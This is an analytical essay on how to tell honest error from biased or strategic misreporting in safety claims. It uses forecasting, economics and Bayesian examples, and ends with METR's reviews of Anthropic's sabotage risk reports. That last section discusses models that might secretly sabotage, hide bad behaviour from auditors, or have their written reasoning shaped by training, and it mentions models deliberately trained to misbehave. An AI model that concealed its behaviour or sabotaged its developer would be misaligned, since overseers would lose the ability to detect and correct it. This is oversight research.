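- When the unbiased developer retests its released systems, the new readings average 10, because the lucky draws don't repeat. The biased staff's new readings average 9, while a disinterested tester gets 10.
- If the test's standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the unbiased developer's published figures are only 0.8 too low. The biased developer's figures remain at least one point too low however precise the test becomes.

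These checks need a fair amount of data. The average of 16 readings has a standard error of 0.5, so a one-point lean would be only just distinguishable from chance. A developer that assesses three or four systems a year would take four or five years to produce that many readings.

Eliasson and Fosgerau also predict that selection distorts estimates for the worst projects most. A system with a true risk of 12 needs a very lucky reading to pass, so if it does, its published figure is about three points too low on average. For a system with a true risk of 8, the figure is only 0.6 points too low. But staff who want to release their systems also have the most reason to understate the risks of the dangerous ones, so this pattern would not show whether the errors were honest.

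### Eight patterns to look for

Direction is one of eight patterns that help to distinguish the four kinds of error:

| Pattern | Random error | Honest systematic error | Motivated bias | Strategic misreporting | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Both ways equally | One way, for or against the firm | Favours the firm | Favours the firm | Outsiders see only the systems that passed |
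| Growth with the stake | No | No | Usually | Yes, unless checks grow too | The most valuable products may be the hardest to assess |
| Growth with discretion | Noise grows, lean does not | Not in any set direction | Lean grows | Lean grows, as lies become harder to catch | More noise also strengthens selection |
| Results just inside a threshold | No cluster | No cluster | Cluster | Cluster | Firms may design products to just meet the limit |
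| Revisions that keep going one way | No | Until the firm fixes its method | Good news counts at once, bad news slowly | Bad news appears when the firm can no longer hide it | Most forecasters revise slowly |
| Harsher checking of bad news | No | Surprising results get checked, good or bad | Yes | Bad results may simply disappear | Bad news is often surprising too |
| Internal and public statements differ | No | No | Little | Yes | Honest colleagues disagree |
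| Response to correction | Retests average the error away | Firm accepts it, whoever benefits | Firm resists costly corrections | Firm behaves while someone is checking | Feedback is slow, and critics can be wrong |

Errors that grow with what the forecaster stands to gain are stronger evidence of bias or deceit than errors that only lean one way, but projects with more at stake are often harder to estimate too. In the study of 258 projects, costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that road estimates were better because American states get most highway money by formula, so they have less need to compete for it with low estimates. The cost of a high-speed railway may also be harder to estimate than that of a road.

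Comparing judgements of the same thing by people in different positions helps to tell honest error from bias. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* (2026) compares two financial analysts who cover the same company at the same time, one of whom shares the chief executive's politics. Analysts whose politics differed from the chief executive's gave more pessimistic and less accurate earnings forecasts. The comparison rules out differences between companies as the explanation, but it also shows that judgements can lean with affiliation even when there is no financial stake. Conversely, a lean that doesn't grow with money may still be motivated, since agents in the experiments by Moore and colleagues leaned towards their clients whether or not their pay depended on it.

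Discretion is also a misleading sign of motive, because giving testers more freedom over their methods usually makes readings of the same system vary more. In the release example, doubling the standard deviation from 2 to 4 lowers the average published reading from 8.4 to 6.8, so the gap grows with discretion even though every estimate is unbiased. To blame motive, an outsider would have to show that the average of all the firm's readings, including those for systems it held back, also moved in its favour.

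Clustering inside a limit has the same weakness. In the release example, 38% of released systems have readings between 9 and 10, more than in any other one-point band, because the middle of the bell curve lies at the limit of 10. It is more informative to compare the results just below the limit with those just above it. If a developer assessed 100 systems honestly, about 19 would have readings between 9 and 10, and about 19 between 10 and 11. If 35 fell just under the limit and three just over it, the developer would need to explain the difference.

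The developer might reply that it kept adding safeguards until each system passed. If so, an independent retest would also put most of the systems near or under the limit, unlike the engineers' rechecks in Gujarat.

### Revisions and rechecks

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, explains that an efficient forecast, one that uses all the information the forecaster has, changes only in response to news. The direction of one revision therefore doesn't help predict the direction of the next. Suppose a developer puts a risk at 4% but expects to raise the figure to 6% next month. It already has reason to think 4% is too low, so it should say 6% now.

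Real forecasts mostly fail this test. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of economies, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of them revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that forecasters absorb news slowly, and that the pattern is consistent with a dislike of large, sudden changes. Forecasters can have either habit without a stake in the answer, so a developer whose risk estimate rises from 4% to 5%, 6% and then 7% may just be slow to absorb news.

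Motivated bias should make a firm slower to respond to bad news than to good. Suppose good news justifies cutting a risk estimate from 8% to 4%, and the firm does so in one step. Later, equally strong bad news justifies going back to 8%, but the firm takes four revisions to get there. A forecaster who only dislikes sudden changes would move about as slowly in both directions.

Rechecks can give a similar comparison. An honest team should recheck surprising results, and unwelcome results are often surprising. How a team treats surprising good news can therefore help show whether it rechecks results because they are surprising or because they are unwelcome. Suppose a new model does much worse at breaking into computer networks than the weaker model it replaces. This makes release easier, but it is odd enough that a careful team would suspect a fault in the test. If a team always investigates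 surprising bad results but never surprising good ones, surprise cannot explain its choices.

### Separating sincere bias from lying

Most of these patterns look much the same whether a firm has fooled itself or is trying to fool others. The best way to tell which is to compare what the firm says in public with what it believes.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found a way to tell sincere over-optimism from deceit without reading anyone's private papers. Analysts at brokerage firms recommend shares to investors and also forecast companies' earnings. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company should be too optimistic in both. One who wants small investors to buy the shares, or wants to please the company's managers, may instead combine a glowing recommendation with a more sober forecast. This second pattern was common, especially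 where analysts' incentives conflicted with investors' interests. Long (2014), in a summary of the paper under the same title, reports that it was stronger among analysts affiliated with the company.

The low forecast may not be the analyst's private view either. Managers like to beat forecasts, so an analyst could please them with a low forecast as well as a favourable recommendation. The mismatch suggests that at least one of the two is strategic, but it does not prove which.

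Actions can also reveal beliefs, as when German banks charged higher interest on loans that they had reported as safe. Internal documents are more direct evidence but easy to misread. Suppose 20 employees independently make honest estimates of a true risk of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and the firm publishes the average. The average will be close to 10, but the highest estimate will typically be about 14. A journalist who obtains a memo containing the highest estimate will find a gap of about four points, even though the published figure is accurate. The memo would be stronger evidence of deceit if it recorded what the people who approved the published figure believed.

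The absence of an incriminating memo doesn't rule out bias or deceit, because sincerely biased staff have nothing incriminating to write down and careful liars avoid putting it in writing.

A firm's response to correction is hard to interpret. In a 2002 study of transport projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that cost estimates had not improved over 70 years. They argued that a whole profession could not keep making the same honest mistake for so long, so the mistake must be deliberate. But if estimates stayed noisy and projects that looked cheap won approval, selection would produce the same gap between estimated and actual costs in every decade. Forecasters may also learn little from a project that takes ten years to finish, when they have moved on to other work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that optimism "calculated on the basis of incentives" is deliberate deception. That is true,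 but people can also lean towards their interests without calculating anything.

Their best evidence of lying comes from interviews by another researcher, Martin Wachs. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its expected passenger numbers to please a local politician. These are direct accounts of people publishing figures they did not believe, but the accounts come from a small number of American transit projects.

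A fairer test is to offer a firm both corrections that raise its risk estimate and corrections that lower it. Suppose a reviewer finds two errors in a risk calculation, one that overstates the risk by two points and one that understates it by two points. An honest firm has no reason to fix one faster than the other. If the next version fixes only the overstatement, the firm can't blame a general slowness to make corrections.

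### Three hard cases

The definitions are harder to apply when a group's average estimate shifts without anyone changing their opinion. Suppose 100 engineers make honest estimates of a risk whose true value is 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone whose estimate is above 10 resigns. The remaining estimates average 8.4, by the same arithmetic as in the release example, although the firm's interests haven't distorted the reasoning of any engineer who stayed. In an earlier version of *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar similarly name self-selection as a source of sincere over-optimism among analysts.

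The reason the worried engineers left determines whether the firm's lean depends on its stake. If managers made life difficult for them because their estimates delayed releases, the lean does depend on the stake, and the firm's figure has a motivated bias even if everyone who produced it was impartial. If they left because they did not want to help build something dangerous, the lean comes from the nature of the work, and I would call it an honest systematic error. The figure is equally wrong either way. An outsider can measure the effect of their leaving by asking former employees for their estimates, or by recording what new recruits think before they start.

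An inherited test method is hard to classify for a similar reason. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how doctors came to prescribe drugs for irregular heartbeats in the hope of preventing heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could threaten survival, and his group judged them by whether patients lived, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took only days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure, and it gradually became the default. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. They are estimated to have caused tens of thousands of deaths or more.

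Some researchers who used the quick measure in the 1980s had no industry funding. Their error was systematic but honest, since they would have used the same method whether or not it benefited the companies. But the method had become standard partly because it suited the companies. Similarly, a developer's staff may be entirely innocent in using a test that their predecessors chose years ago, so the useful evidence is how the firm responded when someone proposed a replacement. If the firm adopted every change that lowered its risk estimates and postponed every change that raised them, its stake in the results explains why the old test survived.

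Sometimes a whole field makes the same mistake. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists grow closer, they become surer of their findings while the findings become less likely to replicate. If university researchers with nothing to gain make the same mistake as the firms, that is some evidence that the firms' error was honest. The evidence is weaker if the firms paid for the conferences, textbooks and early studies the university researchers learned from. In the heart-drug case, agreement between funded and unfunded researchers was not independent confirmation.

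Most of the eight patterns would be missing in such a case. Everyone believes the figure, nobody's estimate varies with their stake, and no internal document contradicts it. Someone from a neighbouring field who uses a different method has the best chance of finding the mistake.

### Can an organisation be biased when none of its members is?

Holman and Bruner argue that industry biased research on heart drugs without corrupting anyone. Morganroth, an early enthusiast for the drugs, held the same views before and after companies funded him. The companies chose him because of those views, and their money helped him publish more, train others and advise regulators. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, lost his contracts after he found potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously.

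A well-funded researcher whose views never change may still have been influenced by the money, since he might have changed his mind without it. Holman and Bruner therefore built a computer model in which funding can't affect what anyone believes. Twenty researchers choose between giving patients a drug and withholding it. Withholding it is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. The researchers run trials of whichever option they think is better, share their results, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. But they measure success in different ways, and some methods make the drug look better than it is.

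A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. These researchers then produce more data, and newcomers are more likely to learn their methods. This funding made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger payments made it less likely still. When everyone used the same method, the company had no influence because it had nobody to favour. Independent grants for the most productive researchers further reduced the group's chance of settling on the better treatment, because the company's money had helped make those researchers productive.

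The same thing could happen inside a firm. Suppose three teams assess one system with different methods and honestly arrive at 7, 10 and 13. If the firm weights them equally, it reports 10. If it gives the first team most of the budget, so that its result counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, the firm reports 8.8, even though no team has changed its estimate.

If the manager chose the first team for its low readings, she was biased. But she may have chosen it because it finishes in a week while the others need three months, and she might not even know that the quick method gives lower readings. The firm's figure still depends on its stake, because a firm that gained nothing from an early release could have waited for the slower teams. The model therefore shows that an organisation can have a motivated bias even if none of its members does, but not how common this is.

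An investigator would learn more about a bias of this kind by finding out which methods and teams the firm had stopped funding, and what results they had produced, than by asking each employee whether they felt under pressure. The employees' answers would not reveal it.

### Does the cause matter to someone relying on the figure?

To make a single decision based on a developer's safety figure, a hospital needs to know how far the figure may be from the truth, but it doesn't need to know the developer's motive. The harm from a wrong figure is the same whether the developer lied or made an honest mistake, and an investigation into motive could take years and might not change what the hospital should do today.

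The cause of an error matters more when judging the firm's next risk estimate. Suppose two developers have both understated risk by two points on small products, and each is now assessing a product worth a hundred times as much. Two points is still a reasonable guess at the correction if the error came from a faulty test, but may be far too little if it came from the developer's stake in the answer, because that stake is now larger. The cause also affects how far to believe the firm's other claims, since a faulty test casts doubt on results from that test, while a lie casts doubt on everything the same people have signed.

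The cause of a misjudgement also determines what would fix it. Teaching planners to forecast better won't help if they already know the real cost and are hiding it. For delusion, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2009) suggest taking an "outside view", which means ignoring the details of a project and looking at how similar projects turned out. For deception, they suggest transparency, accountability and better incentives.

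More testing reduces random error but not systematic error. A better method can correct an honest systematic error, but if the error is motivated, the firm may use whatever discretion it still has to bias the results again. Fines mainly deter lying. If the error comes only from selection, publishing the results for systems that failed would let readers correct for it, and no punishment would be needed.

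Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether an error is honest, motivated or deliberate. They can still start by having an independent tester repeat the firm's measurements, on systems the firm held back as well as those it released. This would reveal most measurement errors, whatever their cause, unless the tester shares the firm's blind spot.

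## How much an interested party's word should count

Probability theory offers a way to decide how much to believe a firm that calls its system safe, even when the listener can't tell whether the firm's errors are honest, motivated or deliberate. The listener estimates how often the firm would say this if the system were safe and how often it would say it if the system were unsafe, then compares the two.

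### Reassurances and warnings

The weight of a statement as evidence for a claim depends on how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. This is the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule the listener multiplies their starting odds that the claim is true by it. If a firm would call a system safe whether it was or not, the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing about the system's safety.

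The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 4 to 1. An unbiased assessor calls 95% of safe systems "safe", and 20% of unsafe ones. Its "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises the odds to 19 to 1 and lowers the chance that the system is unsafe to 5%. A second assessor, biased towards reassurance, calls 98% of safe systems "safe", and 70% of unsafe ones. Its verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which lowers the chance from 20% to about 15%.

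Each assessor issues a warning whenever it does not say "safe". The unbiased assessor warns about 80% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 16. The leaning assessor warns about 30% and 2%, a ratio of 15. The table shows what happens if each of them assesses 1,000 systems, 200 of which are unsafe:

| | Unbiased assessor | Leaning assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems it calls safe | 760 | 784 |
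| Unsafe systems it calls safe | 40 | 140 |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 5% | 15% |
| Safe systems it warns about | 40 | 16 |
| Unsafe systems it warns about | 160 | 60 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 80% | 79% |

When an assessor is biased towards reassurance, its reassurances lose most of their value as evidence. It also warns much less often than an unbiased assessor would, but when it does warn, the listener should believe it nearly as much.

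This result depends on the lean suppressing false alarms as well as true ones. If the leaning assessor still gave false alarms about 5% of safe systems, its warning would raise the estimated probability of danger only to 60%. But an assessor reluctant to warn will usually want stronger evidence first, which should cut false alarms sharply. If the two assessors had equally good tests and differed only in how much evidence they wanted, the reluctant one's warning would be more convincing. It would raise the probability to about 98% if test results followed a bell curve. The leaning assessor's figure is lower in the example because its tests there are also worse.

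The most important number is the 70%, the share of unsafe systems that the leaning assessor calls "safe", and the listener rarely knows it. If that share were 40%, the assessor's reassurance would lower the chance of danger from 20% to 9%. If it were 90%, the chance would fall only to about 19%, and at 98% it would stay at 20%.

### Talk that nobody can check

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed party reporting to a listener whose interests differ from its own. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the informed party reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better when the two sides' interests are closer.

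Suppose a system's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants precautions that match the risk, while the firm wants precautions that match a risk 10 points lower. If the regulator believed the exact figure the firm reported, a firm with a risk of 50 would report 40. The regulator would learn to add 10, the firm would start reporting 30, and the regulator would soon be unable to infer the risk from the figures.

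The firm can still credibly say "low" or "high", provided both sides understand "low" to mean anything under 70. The regulator sets precautions at the middle of each range, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A firm with a risk of 80 wants precautions of 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully says "high". A firm with a risk of 60 wants 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully says "low". A firm with a risk of exactly 70 wants 60, which is 25 points from either level, so it has no preference between them.

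With a 10-point difference between what the two sides want, the firm could not credibly add a third category to "low" and "high". A report of "high" is more precise than a report of "low", because it narrows the risk to a 30-point range rather than a 70-point one. At a 5-point difference the firm could credibly use three categories, and at 25 points nothing it said would be informative.

Real firms have more reason to be truthful than the firm in this example, because they deal with the same regulators for years and can be fined for lying. These deterrents work best on claims that someone could later disprove. Few adequacy judgements can be disproved, so most are closer to the kind of talk Crawford and Sobel described.

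### What silence reveals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two families. Sobel and Crawford pioneered one. In the other, the informed party can withhold facts but can't lie about them, because someone can check.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the second kind with a seller of apples. Customers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples but not how many are inside. If the seller truthfully says "at least six", customers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again,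 the seller with the most to gain from misleading people.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about what he called persuasion games, such as a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. The listener's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any missing fact is as bad as it could be. A firm facing such a listener discloses everything. By this reasoning, if a developer reported ten test results for its last model but only nine for the new one, readers should suspect that the tenth was bad.

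The argument requires the listener to know that something is missing. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 models are unsafe. The developer runs a test that is always right on 50 of them, publishes the 40 good results and hides the 10 bad ones. It also publishes nothing about the 50 models it didn't test, 10 of which are unsafe. A reader who doesn't know which models were tested should put the chance that a model with no published result is unsafe at 20 in 60, or 33%, while a reader who knows that the developer tested that model should put it at 100%.

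The listener also has to be able to take in all the facts. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can absorb only some of a salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable items. Suppose a developer has ten scores out of 100 for how well its safeguards work, and publishes 95, 92 and 90 in a summary with room for only three. The reader should assume that the other seven are no higher than 90. If each score was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, we would expect those seven to average 45 and all ten to average about 59. The three published scores average about 92, so they could be accurate and still be very misleading.

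Some facts are too hard to communicate or check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with scales can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Where buyers can't check quality, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead, and Grossman argues that buyers should be suspicious of anything less than full cover. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for any harm its model causes, but the promise would be worth little in a catastrophe that cost more than the developer owned. A developer may also have innocent reasons for silence, such as not wanting to show attackers how a filter fails.

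Even when these conditions hold, listeners may not draw the right conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, noted that businesses voluntarily disclose much less than the theory predicts, and tested the theory in a laboratory game where senders could prove their quality to receivers. In the published version (Jin and colleagues, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence without repeated feedback. People buying snacks or phones get such feedback, but the public will seldom find out what a developer left out of a safety report.

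### How a layperson can judge experts

These theories treat the listener as someone who can calculate but lacks the facts. Most people reading a safety report also lack the training to assess the facts they do get. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how such a person could reasonably trust one expert over another, and discussed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts make, and how well they answer each other's;
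- whether other experts agree;
- how other experts rate them, including through formal qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thought track records might be the best of these. A layperson can't predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. After enough correct predictions, the layperson has good reason to trust astronomers without knowing any astronomy.

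Some of a developer's claims can be checked this way within weeks, such as a promise that a new model will make fewer coding errors, but a claim that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in 1,000 cannot. An excellent record on claims about coding errors shows that a developer is competent and fairly honest, but not that it can estimate the chance of rare disasters.

Agreement among experts is easier to find but also easier to overrate. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show why. Let H be the claim that a system is safe, and let X and Y be the events that two experts endorse it. The weight of their joint endorsement is

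P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

The second fraction measures what Y adds once the listener has heard X. If Y repeats whatever X says, that fraction is 1, even if X is very reliable. Y adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong, for example because Y ran a separate test. Three independent assessors like the leaning one would lower the chance of danger from 20% to about 8%, while three executives quoting one such assessor would lower it only to 15%.

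Evidence about interests is often among the easiest for a layperson to get, and Goldman thinks laypeople can legitimately use it. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. As with other studies of drug funding, the difference may only mean that companies chose better drugs to study.

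If a firm rarely says its systems are unsafe, its assurances that they are safe are weak evidence, unless few of them are unsafe. Suppose 20 of every 100 systems are unsafe and a firm warns about only five of the 100. Even if every warning is correct, 15 of the 95 systems it calls safe are unsafe, or about 16%. A reader can work this out without knowing how the firm judges safety, but needs a rough idea of how many systems are unsafe. If an AI developer publishes a safety report only when it releases a model, every report will call the model safe enough. Readers then learn nothing from that verdict that they couldn't infer from the release. It would be more useful to know how often the developer holds a model back.

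### Defer, discount or weigh each claim

One response is to defer to the firm anyway, because it knows the most. A biased but informed judge may still be closer to the truth than an impartial one who is guessing. Suppose a firm's risk estimates are three points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1, while an outsider's are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5. The mean squared error is 10 for the firm (3² + 1²) and 25 for the outsider (5²), so someone who had to choose one of them should choose the firm.

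R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes a related case for letting the industry govern itself. It argues that developers and their users best understand how particular AI systems should be used, and that a private body whose safety assurances proved unreliable would lose credibility and money. The second argument is good where failures show up quickly, as they do when software crashes. It is much weaker for disasters that may not happen for decades, since a body that assesses safety poorly could stay in business until then.

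Expertise may also deserve less weight than people assume. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices. He has also argued that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. That seems too strong as a general rule, since German banks predicted defaults well when low estimates did not reduce the capital they had to hold. But those banks had many past defaults to learn from, and nobody estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has a comparable record.

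The opposite response is to discount the firm's conclusions heavily. A reader who sees only a conclusion can't tell how many doubtful points the firm settled in its own favour. The firm's assurance that it has allowed for its own bias adds little, because people in the experiments on auditors and agents underestimated how biased they were. Outsiders who would bear the harm may also reasonably prefer doubting a safe system to trusting an unsafe one.

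A rough correction can be better than none. If a firm's estimates are three points too low, adding anything between zero and six points brings them closer to the truth on average. But adding three points to an unbiased firm's estimates would raise their mean squared error from 1 to 10. Discounting every firm's estimates equally therefore misjudges careful firms, and it also discards good measurements along with doubtful conclusions.

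A third approach is to weigh each claim by how much of it outsiders can check. If a developer reports that its model broke into 9 of 40 test networks, and outside testers have access to the model and the networks, the developer would risk embarrassment by inventing the number, so readers can believe it almost as readily as if it came from the testers. If the developer then infers that the yearly risk is one in 1,000, readers can list its assumptions, replace the doubtful ones with less favourable values and see how much the estimate changes. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable, its expertise does little to support that conclusion.

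This approach takes far more work than the other two, and most people would have to rely on someone else to do it. It can also go wrong if people treat a claim as checked just because somebody could check it. A firm can choose which accurate details to include in a report, and those details may make its conclusion seem better supported than it is, much as a real diploma on the wall makes it easier to believe that a doctor is the best in the world.

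Still, weighing each claim is the best of the three. It trusts the firm's measurements where someone can repeat them, as deference would, and gives little weight to the firm's view of what is acceptable, as discounting would. It also lets a reader give a firm's admissions more weight than its reassurances, which a general rule of trust or distrust would not do.

### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

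Logic textbooks warn against rejecting an argument because of who makes it. A valid proof is still valid if a tobacco company publishes it. By the same standard, critics of AI developers should answer the developers' arguments without bringing up the developers' finances.

The objection is correct about arguments that readers can check for themselves. Goldman calls it direct justification when a hearer comes to accept an argument's premises and sees that they support its conclusion. If a developer says that an attacker who makes ten independent attempts against a filter that blocks 97% of attempts has a 26% chance of getting through at least once, anyone with a calculator can confirm the arithmetic, so the developer's interests are irrelevant.

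But the reader can't confirm with a calculator that the attempts are independent, or that the 97% came from a realistic test. The reader has to trust the developer on both points, so the developer's reliability becomes part of the evidence. Goldman compares this to hearing someone describe passing cars while your eyes are closed. If you open them and find that the speaker is blindfolded, you have good reason to stop believing the descriptions, though you've learned nothing new about the cars.

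*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman's approach, agrees with him that laypeople have little hope of settling expert disputes by assessing the issue themselves. Most readers of a safety report are in this position for much of it. If they ignored who wrote it, they would be giving up evidence they can assess and relying on evidence they can't.

A source's interests can matter even when the reader can follow every step of an argument. An advocate may give five sound reasons for a conclusion and omit a consideration that outweighs them. The five reasons are as good as they would be from anyone else, but the reader has more reason to look for omissions if the author gains from them.

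A firm's interest in being believed doesn't refute what it says. A reassurance with a likelihood ratio of 1.4 is still weak evidence that a system is safe. It would be evidence of danger only if the firm were more likely to reassure people about unsafe systems than safe ones. That could happen if the firm spoke up only when it was in trouble, but the listener would need a reason to think so.

### Warnings that serve the firm

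The worked example assumed that a warning harms the firm that gives it. An admission against interest is a statement that harms the speaker if people believe it, and some warnings don't meet this definition. A developer that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. A developer that calls for strict rules may expect them to hurt smaller rivals more than they hurt it.

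R Street makes the second point using the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans removed their legal competition. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. It argues that developers have a strong motive to seek protection because competition is intense, with quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models down about 80% since 2023.

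R Street shows why a developer might exaggerate a danger, but doesn't test whether any particular warning was false. It grants that many safety advocates are sincere and that firms may share their concerns. Its argument is mainly about why firms support regulation.

A firm with the opposite bias, one that gains from alarm, might warn about 98% of unsafe systems and 70% of safe ones. Its warning would raise the chance of danger from 20% to only 26%, while its reassurance would lower it to under 2%. Whichever way a firm leans, its statements lose most of their weight when they serve its interests and keep it when they go against them.

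A listener therefore has to work out how much a warning costs the firm that gives it. "Our model can break into corporate networks" advertises the model, although it may also oblige the firm to pay for more safeguards. If the firm expects the publicity to bring in $30 million of extra business and $5 million of extra costs, the warning isn't an admission against interest. "Our filter failed on one request in ten" has no promotional value and may drive customers away. A warning about AI in general costs a developer less than one about its own product, and a warning about a competitor's product may cost it nothing. Delaying a release is better evidence than words because the firm gives up revenue, but firms also delay products that aren't commercially ready.

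Holden Karnofsky's remark about the pressure Anthropic's safety policy created could embarrass the company. It therefore deserves more weight than his belief that the pressure did no harm, which favours the company.

A warning that serves the speaker may still be true. People who sell smoke alarms gain from warning about fires, and fires are a real danger. If a firm would issue the same warning whatever the facts, the listener should go back to their original estimate, 20% in this example, rather than conclude the danger is imaginary. They can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the firm. A specific claim about hacking ability is easier to test than most reassurances, so outsiders may not need to guess the firm's motive.

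### The cost of discounting too much

Distrusting a reassurance can do harm too, because it can keep people from using a safe system. Suppose using a safe system is worth $1 million to a hospital, and using an unsafe one costs it $10 million. The hospital should then use a system only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 9%. In the earlier example, that chance was 5% after a reassurance from the unbiased assessor and 15% after one from the leaning assessor, so the hospital should rely only on the unbiased assessor's reassurance.

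Over 1,000 such decisions, hospitals that mistake the leaning assessor for the unbiased one will use 784 safe systems and 140 unsafe ones, and lose $616 million overall. Hospitals that mistake the unbiased assessor for the leaning one will use no systems, and miss out on the $360 million they would have earned overall by using 760 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones.

Too much trust is the more expensive mistake in this case, but that depends on the stakes. If an unsafe system cost $5 million, hospitals that believed the biased assessor would still come out $84 million ahead, while those that ignored the unbiased assessor would forgo $560 million. For a system that could kill thousands of people, it makes sense to discount an interested party's word much more heavily.

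Distrust also gives firms less reason to pay for tests or publish the results, because careful testing does nothing for a firm's reputation if nobody will believe what it reports. Milgrom notes that his model also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman never says anything useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. But a public convinced that companies always lie could behave much like that buyer, and would then miss the companies' admissions too.

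Listeners have the most reason not to discourage those admissions. Suppose two developers have the same flaw in their safeguards and only one admits it. A customer who leaves that developer for the silent one is no safer, and gives both developers a reason to keep quiet next time.

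## AI developers' risk reports compared with outside reviews

Readers of an AI developer's risk report usually see only what the developer chose to publish. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the nonprofit METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments, after reading non-public versions and, in most cases, questioning the company. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but it found many of the arguments weak, and in one review it said that the report's own evidence would probably not have convinced it.

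All five reviews concern Anthropic, so they can't show whether it reasons better or worse than OpenAI or Google. METR has also tested OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, but testing a model is different from checking its developer's written argument that the model is safe.

### The pilot report of 2025

Anthropic wrote its first such report as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety policy. The report covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's wishes, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's announcement, rated this risk very low but not fully negligible for the models it had deployed by summer 2025. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have stable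 dangerous goals. It then considered nine ways sabotage might happen.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually good access. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic also answered questions in writing and on calls. But METR managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how far the company had scaled up training.

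METR agreed with the overall conclusion and with the low rating for all nine pathways, but only "mostly" agreed with two of the three main claims. It objected to some of the evidence as irrelevant. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily outsiders could trick Opus 4 as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two had little to do with each other. Anthropic's auditors had also detected models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but METR thought the misbehaviour in those trials was so common and surprising that detecting it was little evidence that the auditors would find something subtle. METR's most serious objections were that Opus 4 might conceal bad behaviour more easily than Anthropic had allowed for.

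An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, and the published version lists 12. Some of the 12 were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

One change, to what Anthropic reported about training on a model's written reasoning, matters more than the number of changes. Developers often read this reasoning to see what the model is trying to do, but it becomes less useful as evidence if training rewards reasoning that looks good. Anthropic first told METR that its training had done this only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the extent might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

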